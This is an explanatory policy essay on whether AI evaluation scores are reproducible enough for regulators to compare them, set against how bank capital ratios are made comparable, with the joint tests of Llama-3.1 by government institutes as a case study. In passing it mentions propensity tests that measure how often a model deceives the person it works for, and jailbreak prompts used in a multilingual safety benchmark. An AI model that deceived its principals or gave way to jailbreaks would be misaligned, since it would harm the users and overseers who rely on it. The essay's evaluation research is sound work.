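# Reproducibility of AI evaluation scores as a basis for regulatory comparison

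## What an evaluation score is and what regulators would compare

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and several governments now test them too. The tester usually summarises a model's results on a set of tasks as a single number, the evaluation score, which is most often the share of tasks the model solved. European Union law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run such tests. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) pointed out that this requirement came before there was any standard for the quality of the tests.

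Bank supervisors use the capital ratio, which is a bank's loss-absorbing capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (its assets, each multiplied by a weight that reflects its risk). Banks compute it under shared rules, so a supervisor can compare two banks or hold both to one minimum. Could a regulator use AI evaluation scores the same way if one came from a company in California and the other from a government laboratory in London? Shared rules for these evaluations are still new. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement body, published a draft guide to testing language models in January 2026. NIST acknowledged in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

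### How a score comes about

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient example because the way companies produced their scores on it is unusually well documented. It consists of 500 programming tasks, in each of which the model receives a real project's code and a bug report and has to write the fix. OpenAI has since concluded that the scores no longer indicate much about programming ability. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026), an online post whose writer also wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark, reconstructs how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran it, and all three ran it differently.

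A tester first decides what to measure, then looks for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. *Best Practice*, official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), describes the procedure step by step and refers readers to NIST's draft guide for more detail. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to inspect items by hand, to avoid benchmarks so easy that all strong models score near the top, and to consider whether a model's training data included the questions. Developers do not always run every item. On a 500-task benchmark, Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and later models on all 500, while OpenAI used a subset of 477 from its o3-mini model onwards. A model that solved 350 of those 477 tasks would score 73.4%, but its score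 on the full set could be anywhere from 70.0% to 74.6%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks it solved.

Next the tester writes the prompt, the text that presents the item to the model. The tester also chooses settings such as reasoning effort, which is roughly how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools or computing budget so that the model shows the ability being tested. The Network warns testers to do this on items they will not score, since otherwise they fit the setup to the scored items.

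The next step is the run, one pass of the model through the benchmark. On a multiple-choice test the model only has to answer, but on a task like repairing software it has to act as an agent, which means opening files, trying a change, checking the result and trying again. To do this it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and manages its steps (some sources call it a harness). Anthropic's scaffold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered a command line, a file editor and a planning tool; for Claude 4 it dropped the planning tool. Because a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, testers often run several trials. Anthropic averaged over 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7, and Google averaged over 10 for Gemini 3.

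Testers then grade the model's answers. In SWE-bench Verified, a program checks whether the repaired code passes a set of tests. Multiple-choice answers are just as easy to mark. A free-form answer, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment, needs grading by a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers against written criteria. The Network wants testers to check a judge model's grades against human grades on a representative sample.

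Last, the tester combines the results of repeated attempts into a score, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each item in a benchmark on each attempt, independently of its other attempts, and tries each item five times. The plain average is 60%. The score is 68% if the tester gives credit when most of the five attempts succeed, and 99% if one success is enough. All three methods are legitimate, but they measure different things: typical performance, performance with a vote, and the chance that a persistent user gets a solution at least once. When OpenAI reported results on AIME, a mathematics competition, it cut the number of answers pooled in a vote from 64 for o1 to 8 for o3.

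An average score can also be interpreted in two ways, which NIST distinguishes in AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks. It can describe performance on the benchmark's particular questions, or estimate performance on the wider population of questions from which they come. A regulator nearly always wants the estimate, which is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population.

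### Capability tests and safety tests

SWE-bench Verified is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. Safety tests measure what a model refuses, what it resists and what it tends to do. A tester may send a model requests for help with a cyberattack and count the refusals. Specialists may also try to break through the model's protections, in which case the tester reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce forbidden output or behaviour. Tests of a model's tendencies, called propensity tests in the literature, place it in a staged situation and record, for example, how often it deceives the person it works for.

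When a model declines to write attack code, the refusal counts as a success in a safety test but makes the item useless in a capability test, because it doesn't show whether the model could have written the code. A score is therefore very hard to interpret unless evaluators report whether the developer's safeguards were on.

The purpose of a test also dictates its setup, which can conflict with standardisation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. OpenAI recommends that testers use the strongest credible setup for a particular model when they want to support a claim about its ability. For a comparison, it recommends that they hold tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared scaffold or a standard set of them, which may suit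 one model better than another. The Network similarly holds that grading should always be the same across models, but that how strictly testers standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. OpenAI has a stake in how others test its products, but the point does not depend on its good faith. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may need a different test from one who wants to know which of two models is more dangerous, because results from the strongest setup for each model can be a poor basis for comparing them.

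### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) issued in its current form in 2012, defines repeatability as agreement between results obtained with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, conditions and place over a short time. For AI tests, this means that the same tester repeats the same test and gets the same score. Reproducibility is agreement when places, operators and measuring systems differ. The vocabulary allows procedures to differ as well, but a narrower sense is more useful to a regulator, in which different testers get the same score when they apply the same procedure to the same model.

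In a hypothetical case, two laboratories test one model on the same 200 questions, following the same written instructions. Laboratory A runs the test five times and gets 61, 62, 61, 60 and 61%. Laboratory B gets 70, 71, 70, 69 and 70%. The score is repeatable within each laboratory but not reproducible between them. The scores differ because the instructions set no limit on the length of an answer, and A's software cut long answers off before the model reached its conclusion.

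Statisticians can put numbers on this. The standard for comparing laboratories, ISO 5725, adds two variances, as *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

The repeatability variance σ_r² measures the scatter within one laboratory, σ_L² measures the variance between laboratories, and their sum σ_R² is the reproducibility variance. In the invented case, σ_r² is 0.5 and σ_L² is about 40.4, so the standard deviation is 0.7 points within a laboratory and 6.4 points when the laboratory can also vary. Someone who saw only A's five runs would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about nine. Two laboratories are, however, far too few for a serious estimate.

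Repeatability is not guaranteed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes an attempt to use language models behind shared commercial services as measuring instruments. Byte-identical requests sent again the next day to the same model name produced an agreement of 0.78, below the 0.99 required by the study's plan. Rankings repeated within the same period correlated at only 0.40, against a required 0.90. These thresholds were the study's own and stricter than many users would need, but a correlation of 0.40 is low by any standard.

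Suppose the two laboratories agree on a limit and both then get 70%. Suppose also that the questions are meant to measure whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols, but the test's writers tended to make the correct option the longest, and the model has learned from other tests to prefer long options. Any laboratory will now reproduce the 70%, but the score is almost no evidence that the model can find such errors. This is a failure of validity, which more careful repetition cannot fix. Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, therefore ask for instruments that give consistent results and also for results that generalise beyond the test. Paskov and colleagues list internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability, and RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025)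 collects practices for the first three, from the design of a test to its documentation.

Regulators want comparable scores, meaning that the difference between two scores can be read as a difference between the models. In metrology, the length of a rod is expressed as a number and a unit, and it does not matter who measured it or with what. The Rockwell hardness of a piece of steel, say 43.5 HRC, is expressed as a number and a reference to a measurement procedure, and it has no meaning without that procedure. Evaluation scores also depend on the procedure, so "70% on SWE-bench Verified" is incomplete without the items, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the averaging rule.

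### Who produces the scores

Developers produce most evaluation scores. They have every version of the model, with and without safeguards, and can run a test as often as they can pay for it. They also have a product to launch. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how a team might plan ten trials, lose three to technical faults in the last week and publish an average over five. This can happen without bad intent, but developers do have incentives to seek high scores on some tests and low scores on others. A high score in programming helps sell the model, whereas a high score on a test of dangerous abilities may bring delays and costly protections. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, warned that developers could choose the tests that suit them or train a model on the questions later used to assess it.

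The second group consists of government bodies, called "institutes" here. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with such a body. Some public testing is open to any developer. Defense One (2026) reports on a voluntary NIST programme that supplies unseen data, common metrics and scoring, at first for image analysis. Institutes have no model to sell, but they also have no right of access to developers' models. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The wish list in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* indicates what is at stake in such agreements: the ability to switch safeguards on and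 off, access for further training of the model, technical discussions with the developer's staff, and enough time.

Independent evaluators make up the rest. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour, have had access to the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company got little access. Evaluators that have such a relationship therefore have a reason to protect it.

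UK AISI asks developers for their internal results to calibrate its own, and the Network advises testers to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch bugs, but a tester who looks for errors mainly when their score differs from the developer's will tend to end up near the developer's score. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence that the score is reproducible than if neither had seen the other's result.

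### Four things a regulator might do with a score

How closely scores must agree depends on how they are used. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute considered evaluations most viable for exploring risks, less viable for investigating a particular model or company, and least viable as a condition for a licence. These uses can be divided more finely into four cases, based on the precision each requires.

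The least demanding use of a score is to *describe one model*. A ministry might want to know whether a new model can find errors in laboratory protocols or does so only occasionally. The difference between 61% and 70% hardly matters here, provided the test measures that ability.

To *rank models*, a regulator needs only the differences between scores to be right. Errors that affect all models equally cancel out, so a laboratory that tests every model in the same way can rank them even if all its scores are too low. Errors may not cancel when the scores come from different laboratories. Suppose laboratory A, with its faulty cut-off, gives model X 61% and laboratory B gives model Y 66%. Y seems five points better, but B would have given X 70%. Errors can also affect models unequally within one laboratory. If Y writes longer answers than X, A's cut-off lowers Y's score more.

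To *check a fixed threshold*, the level itself has to be right. Let a rule attach extra duties to any model that scores 65% or more. Model X escapes them in laboratory A and incurs them in laboratory B, and a developer who may choose the laboratory has in effect chosen the verdict. The threshold is also bound to the procedure for which somebody set it, so a better scaffold or a different averaging rule can move a model across the line without any change in the model. (The order of the uses is a rule of thumb. A threshold thirty points away is easier to check than a ranking of two models that are one point apart.)

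The most demanding use is to *accept another country's result* without retesting. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that companies can operate across borders at lower cost if countries standardise their tests, even where their rules differ. But the authority that accepts the score did not watch the run, may not see the test items and cannot correct the setup. It therefore has to know in advance how far the foreign laboratory's results typically lie from its own on that kind of test (σ_L in the formula above). In chemistry or materials testing, laboratories measure this difference by sending identical samples around and comparing the results. The equivalent for AI is to have several governments test the same model.

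## How comparable bank capital ratios are

For more than a decade, bank supervisors have asked many banks to assess the same borrowers or the same hypothetical trades, and measured how much their answers differ. The answers differ considerably, but supervisors still use the capital ratio.

### Who sets each part of the ratio

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the rules for both parts, and its members turn these standards into national law. Its *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum for total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets and the minimum for Common Equity Tier 1, the capital that absorbs losses best, at 4.5%. Various buffers are added to these minimums.

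The Committee also defines what counts as capital. Common Equity Tier 1, for example, consists mostly of common shares and retained earnings. Countries still treat a few items, such as software, differently. In *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026) judge these differences small compared with those in risk-weighted assets.

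Under the standardised approach, the rules fix a risk weight for each type of asset, so a loan of 100 with a weight of 50% counts as 50. With its supervisor's approval, a bank may instead use internal models for some risks. For a loan, it then estimates the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. Under the "advanced" option, it also estimates the loss given default, the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Under the "foundation" option, the rules set that share. A prescribed formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. The weight rises in proportion to the loss given default, so a bank that expects to lose 45% of a defaulted loan assigns it 1.5 times the weight that a bank expecting to lose 30% would.

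A bank with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a capital ratio of 10%. If its model puts the same assets at 80, the ratio is 12.5%, although the bank has neither raised capital nor sold any loans. Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, limits this effect with an output floor, which prevents risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach. If the standardised figure is 150, the floor is 0.725 × 150 = 108.75. The bank must use this figure instead of 80, so its ratio drops to 9.2%.

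A bank with the same capital and assets but no models would have to count the full 150, so its ratio would be 6.7%, which is below the minimum. The floor therefore narrows the gap between the two banks but does not close it. Permission to use models can still raise a ratio by up to 38% (1/0.725 = 1.38).

### Thirty-two banks assess the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), a study of the loans and other assets that banks hold outside their trading business, found that average risk weights ranged from 11% to 62% across 67 banks. Much of this variation is intended, since a bank that lends mainly to home buyers should have lower risk weights than one that lends to small companies. The Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation to real differences in risk, and the rest to differences in practice among banks and national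 supervisors.

The three-quarters figure is rough. The mix of asset types explained about half of the variation, and the Committee tentatively estimated that real risk and practice contributed about equally to the differences within each type. The Committee could not be more definite because nobody knows the true risk of a loan portfolio.

To keep differences in the actual risk of banks' portfolios from affecting the comparison, the Basel Committee gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers: 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported its probability of default for every listed borrower to which it had an exposure, and its loss given default if it estimated that too. Because banks reported only on borrowers to which they had real exposures, they mostly gave the estimates they used in their own capital calculations.

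The banks largely agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier, but a minimum ratio depends on how risky each borrower is, and the banks disagreed about that.

To measure how much differences in risk weights affect capital ratios, the Committee recalculated each bank's ratio using the group's median risk weights. For example, a bank might have a ratio of 10%, with exposures to governments, banks and companies accounting for 40 of its 100 in risk-weighted assets. If its weights for those exposures are 20% below the median, using the median weights raises the 40 to 50 and the total to 110, so the ratio falls to 9.1%.

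For 22 of the 32 banks, the recalculated ratio was within one percentage point of the original 10%. The average change, up or down, was 0.8 points. The most lenient bank's ratio fell by 2.2 points, and the most cautious bank's rose by 1.8. The largest fall is nearly as large as the conservation buffer, the 2.5% of risk-weighted assets that every bank has to hold above the minimum as protection in bad times.

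These numbers probably understate the effect on a whole bank. The three groups of borrowers accounted for about 40% of the banks' credit-risk-weighted assets, and the calculation assumed that each bank was average in everything else. If a bank deviated by the same amount in all its lending, the effect would be about two and a half times as large. The Committee advised caution with this larger estimate because banks that were lenient towards one group of borrowers were not always lenient towards another, and because banks may have longer records for other kinds of lending, such as retail loans, which makes estimates easier.

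Large, well-known borrowers seldom default, so banks have little evidence of how much they would recover if one did. For many of the governments they assessed, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. When the Basel Committee replaced each bank's estimate with the median, the spread in risk weights fell by about 70% for governments and by roughly a third for companies. Committee staff and supervisors visited 12 of the banks and found that some outliers had applied data on medium-sized firms to very large ones, while others had adjusted their estimates by expert judgement because they had no reliable data. The Committee stressed that an outlier's estimates are not necessarily wrong.

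A companion study of market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, was the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013). Fifteen banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical trading portfolios, and their results differed by about as much as the estimates for loans. That December, the Committee's *Second report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets* (2013) extended the exercise to more representative and complex positions. Variation was again significant and typically grew with the complexity of the position, according to a law firm's summary, Regulation Tomorrow's *Second BCBS report on analysis of risk weighted assets for market risk* (2013).

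### What has changed since 2013

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works on common banking rules, runs benchmarking exercises every year, and its results for loans suggest slow convergence. According to the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), the range of banks' average probability of default for corporate loans, excluding the most extreme banks, shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The middle half of the banks stayed about as far apart as before, so the narrowing came from banks further from the middle. Estimates of loss given default showed no clear trend.

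This is weaker evidence than the 2013 exercise, because the averages describe each bank's own loans. Banks may have become more alike in how they estimate risk, or only in whom they lend to. The EBA therefore also compared the estimates with the defaults banks had recorded over ten years. Banks with more defaults reported higher default probabilities on average. But banks with similar records still reported very different probabilities, and the EBA concluded that underlying risk alone did not seem to justify the spread.

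The same banks agree more closely on the probability of default when they estimate it for their capital ratio than when they estimate it for their accounts, where the regulatory floors and required margins of caution do not apply. For corporate loans under the advanced approach, the standard deviation across banks was 40% of the mean for the capital estimates and 74% for the accounting estimates. Some of this difference is deliberate, since accounting estimates are supposed to respond more to the state of the economy, but the comparison gives some idea of what the capital rules achieve.

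EBA (2026) reported on the internal models that 43 banks use for trading. Variation in the banks' estimates of value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, was historically low. Their estimates of the same measure for a period of market stress still varied more.

### Do banks understate their risks?

Bank managers tend to regard capital as an expensive way to fund lending, and risk weights determine how much of it they need. If a bank has to hold capital of 14% of its risk-weighted assets, a model that reduces those assets from 100 to 80 cuts the requirement from 14 to 11.2. The bank can use the difference to lend more or to pay its shareholders. US authorities make their largest banks calculate their capital ratios with and without most internal models. Baudino and colleagues describe this as a way to rely less on "potentially optimistic internal models".

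Low modelled risk weights do not prove that banks manipulate them. Regulators set standardised weights cautiously, so an accurate model should often produce lower ones. In the 2013 study, the average loss given default for companies was 33% at banks on the advanced approach, against 40% at banks on the foundation approach. Banks may have understated their estimates, or those with well-secured loans may have been the keenest to use their own. The common list of borrowers cannot settle the matter either. Eight banks were markedly more cautious than the median and two were markedly more lenient, but if all banks had understated their estimates, the median would have fallen too.

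Supervisors' judgements are more direct evidence. In questionnaires the EBA collected on 87 institutions for its 2025 exercise, supervisors typically found about 10 to 13% of the estimates in several portfolios unjustifiably low, and rarely found more than 5% unjustifiably high. Unjustified errors therefore seem to favour the banks by at least two to one. However, EU law obliges supervisors to act when an unexplained deviation lowers a bank's capital requirement, so they may look harder for errors of that kind.

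However, the average probabilities of default that banks reported were higher than the ten-year default rates in every type of lending, so banks are not free to report whatever suits them. The incentive seems to affect estimates mainly where data are scarce and the rules leave room for judgement.

### Variation under a prescribed formula

Regulators could stop banks from using their own models and have every bank apply one formula. The standardised approach for trading comes close to this. It prescribes how a bank turns the sensitivities of its positions (how much they gain or lose when a price moves) into a capital requirement. In theory, banks with identical positions should get almost identical results.

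The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) measures how close they come. Its measure is the interquartile dispersion:

(Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)

A quarter of the banks' results for a portfolio lie below Q1 and a quarter lie above Q3. In the 2025 exercise the average dispersion was 8%. Quartiles of 92 and 108, for example, produce a dispersion of 8%, and a bank at Q3 then needs 17% more capital for the same position than a bank at Q1. Dispersion varied by market, from 2% for currencies to 13% for shares.

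The largest cause of dispersion was that banks interpreted an instruction about currency risk differently. That instruction was part of the exercise, not the capital rules. Some banks also assigned positions to the wrong category, and each category has its own risk weight. In one commodity portfolio, the EBA found correct sensitivities but a suspicious choice of category, which substantially changed the capital requirement. It warned supervisors to check such assignments in real portfolios too. A separate check of the step that combines the sensitivities into one figure found no dispersion in most portfolios, though only about a quarter of the banks supplied the data for it. The calculation seems easier to standardise than the decisions about its inputs.

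The average dispersion fell from 16% in 2022 to 13% in 2023 and 11% in 2024, which the EBA attributes to better data and better implementation by the banks. The EBA still singled out seven banks for further review by their supervisors after the latest round.

### Twenty-nine banks in seven jurisdictions

Capital ratios are also hard to compare between countries because national authorities choose how far to go beyond the Basel minimum and how freely banks may use models. In a study published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements in July 2026, Baudino and colleagues examined 29 banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. They had to collect much of the data by hand from the banks' reports.

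The table gives their averages for the end of 2025. The last column is the product of the first two and shows roughly how much capital the rules require for every 100 of total assets.

| Home of the banks | Required capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Risk-weighted assets, % of total assets | Required capital per 100 of total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16.2 | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| Switzerland | 15.0 | 30.5 | 4.6 |
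| European banking union | 14.7 | 28.0 | 4.1 |
| United States (standardised) | 14.0 | 44.9 | 6.3 |
| China | 12.0 | 54.9 | 6.6 |
| Japan | 11.9 | 27.9 | 3.3 |
| Canada | 11.6 | 30.9 | 3.6 |

British banks face the highest required ratio and Chinese banks one of the lowest, yet Chinese banks need about 50% more capital than British banks for the same amount of assets. The table includes only binding requirements. Canadian supervisors also expected their banks to hold a further 3.5%, which would raise Canada's last figure to 4.7. The banks' assets are not equally risky, and the available data do not cleanly separate differences in real risk from differences in how it is measured. If the assets were equally risky, ranking the countries by the first column alone would put them in badly the wrong order.

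Baudino and colleagues partly adjusted for differences in rules by recalculating the risk-weighted assets of banks in the European banking union, Canada, Switzerland and Japan under the US restriction on models. The median rose from 28% to 36% of total assets, compared with 45% for the American banks, so the restriction accounts for about half of the gap. The researchers attribute the rest to differences in the banks' portfolios, since American banks hold fewer mortgages. They also see signs that authorities that allow lower risk weights compensate by requiring higher ratios. Two countries can therefore have similar levels of protection but quite different ratios.

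Baudino and colleagues calculate that the output floor, once fully applied at 72.5%, would raise the risk-weighted assets of every bank in this group except one. When the floor determines the total, a bank's own model no longer affects its ratio, and the remaining variation comes from how banks apply the standardised rules. But countries are introducing the floor at different speeds. China has applied the full 72.5% since January 2024. The European banking union started at 50% in 2025 and should reach 72.5% by 2030, while Canada has stopped at 67.5% for now. The US authorities proposed in March 2026 to omit the floor and abolish internal models for credit risk.

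### Why supervisors can still use the ratio

Abolishing models everywhere would make ratios more uniform, but fixed weights distinguish less finely between safe and risky loans, and a bank that gains nothing from better risk measurement has less reason to invest in it. The Basel Committee also considered some diversity desirable for the stability of the whole system. If every bank used the same model and it understated the risk of a certain kind of bond, all of them would be tempted to buy that bond, and all would try to sell it when the model changed. Using different models makes such simultaneous selling less likely.

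This is a good argument for different methods, but a weaker one for very different capital requirements. The Committee itself held that different practices should not produce material differences in the result. Diversity also does little for the public if banks choose a permitted method mainly because it gives lower numbers.

Supervisors can use the ratio because they know roughly where it can go wrong and by how much. Capital has common definitions, so most of the disagreement is in the denominator. Outside auditors check the accounts from which the calculation starts, although their audit does not verify every risk weight. A supervisor must also approve a bank's model before the bank uses it, and can inspect the model and demand changes, but approval is slow. The EU's programme to repair internal models was largely due by January 2022, and according to the EBA some supervisors expected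 to finish parts of it only in 2026.

The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from a lenient model. Basel III also includes a cruder safeguard, the leverage ratio, which requires high-quality capital of at least 3% of a bank's exposures, whatever their risk weights. This requirement is the same for safe and risky banks of the same size, but a bank cannot improve its ratio by using optimistic estimates of default risk.

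Supervisors learn the margin of error in capital ratios from repeated common exercises. A supervisor who knows that modelling practice alone can move a ratio of 10% by a percentage point will give little weight to a difference between 10.2% and 10.6%, and will look more closely at a bank whose estimates are far from those of its peers. AI regulators have had much less time to learn the equivalent margin for evaluation scores, and have only a few joint tests to learn it from.

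## What happened when governments tested the same model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes separately tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, and compared their scores. Meta had released the model for anyone to download, so no institute depended on Meta for access. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, published each institute's results, which it rarely did for later exercises.

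The institutes wanted to learn how to test together more than they wanted to measure Llama's abilities. They chose three public benchmarks, accepting that strong models probably already scored near the top on at least two of them. Only the US institute ran the test of knowledge in 14 languages, so results can be compared only on the other two, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0.

### One model, three institutes

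GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain of thought. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the US test and 89.9% in Singapore's. It scored 94.8% in the UK's.

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on how many tokens (word fragments) the model could write, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. A limit that is too low cuts off the reasoning before the answer, and software that looks in the wrong place marks a right answer as wrong. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, so about six in ten of the errors in its first result (6.3 of 10.1 percentage points)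 came from the testing software, not the model.

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. The model answers questions about a passage, but the passage does not contain the answer to some of them, and the model should recognise this. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

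F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "Norman Conquest" and the model writes "Norman Conquest of England", recall is 1, precision is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. On an unanswerable question, the model gets 1 if it declines to answer and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. A correct but wordy answer loses points, so telling a model to be brief can raise its score without improving its understanding of the passage.

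On this test, the three teams deliberately prompted the model differently to see how much prompting affected the score. The UK team gave basic instructions and no examples, and scored 73.3. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples, and scored 77.5. The US team gave no examples, but it asked for chain of thought, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving them for this benchmark. It scored 82.7.

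### The spread between institutes

The standard deviation between institutes measures how far their scores typically lie from the average. For three results x₁, x₂ and x₃ with mean x̄, it is

s = √[((x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + (x₃ − x̄)²) / 2]

For SQuAD 2.0 the mean is 77.8, the three deviations are −0.3, −4.5 and 4.9, and s is 4.7.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation between institutes |
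|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after the repair | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 4.7 |

The UK and US institutes reported error margins of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and Singapore reported none. The institutes' scores differed by more than ten times these margins on SQuAD 2.0, and by about six times on GSM8K before the repair. Someone who had only the US result for SQuAD 2.0, 82.7 ± 0.3, could not have known that another competent government team would get 73.3.

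The Network did not define the margins, but on GSM8K they match the standard error for its test set of about 1,300 questions. If they are standard errors, they describe how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind. All three institutes used the same benchmark, so chance in the choice of questions can hardly explain why their scores differ. Even the remaining 1.6-point gap between the UK and the US may come from the setup, since the two institutes that used the same worked examples ended up 0.2 points apart and only the third, which did not use them, had a different score.

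Three testers are too few to estimate the spread with any precision. If institutes' results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it, or from 2.5 to 30 points for SQuAD 2.0. If the true value were 4.7 points, two institutes' scores would differ by less than 13 points (2.8 × 4.7) in 95% of cases, which is a wide margin for a regulator who wants to accept a foreign score.

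The corrected figure of 0.9 also makes the institutes' testing look more reliable than it was. They looked for errors because their scores disagreed, and had no reason to keep looking once the scores agreed. If all three had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed it. A regulator who receives a score from abroad without such a joint review should expect a figure closer to 3.4.

### A fault and a choice

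Singapore's first GSM8K score resulted from faulty settings. The transcripts revealed the fault, and the teams could fix it because they had each other's logs. Debugging cannot close the gap between the UK and US results on SQuAD 2.0, because no team made a mistake and both results are valid. The UK result shows roughly what the model does when a user asks it plainly, and the US result shows what it can do after an expert has worked on the prompt. Similarly, a supervisor can correct a bank that puts a position in the wrong category, but two banks can both follow the rules while using different approved models.

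A threshold of 80 on SQuAD 2.0 would cover the model under the US approach but not under the other two. To remove such a gap in scores, the institutes would have to agree on a prompt, or at least on how much work to put into one, though their agreement would not make it the right prompt.

Faults in a test are sometimes hard to distinguish from choices. A token limit that cuts off answers is a fault if the tester overlooked it, but a tester with little money may set a low limit deliberately. The teams discussed registering their methods before a test, which would at least show whether such a limit was deliberate. They also reported results for several prompting strategies together so that readers could see the range of scores. A range is more informative than any single score in it, but it is hard to use in a rule that needs one number.

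### Ten languages, mostly one tester

In the US institute's multilingual test, Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes made languages the subject of its second exercise. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The Network's summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), appeared at a meeting in Paris that February. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

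The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from existing safety benchmarks. The full set for one language had 699 prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards). Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the prompts in ten languages. A judge model graded the answers, and then people from the participating institutes graded them again. The human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and protection was weakest against jailbreaking.

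The judge model and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content.

Such errors do not cancel out. The Japanese team published a full count for 400 answers from each model. People rejected 81 of the first model's answers, and the judge model rejected 41 of those. People rejected 30 of the second model's answers, and the judge model rejected 11 of those. The judge model never rejected an answer that people had accepted. The share of acceptable answers was therefore 80% by human grading and 90% by the judge model for the first model, and 92.5% and 97% for the second. A government that relied on the judge model would rate both models too highly and would measure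 a gap of 7.5 points between them, where human graders found nearly 13.

The human grades are not an absolute standard either. Graders could see which model had written an answer and the judge model's verdict, and the Japanese team recommended hiding both in future. In at least one case, French and English graders judged similar answers differently because they disagreed about how much detail makes an answer harmful.

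Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers according to Canadian law and found that this invalidated some items. One prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. Two countries that want to exchange scores on such a benchmark would first have to agree on which country's law to use to define harm.

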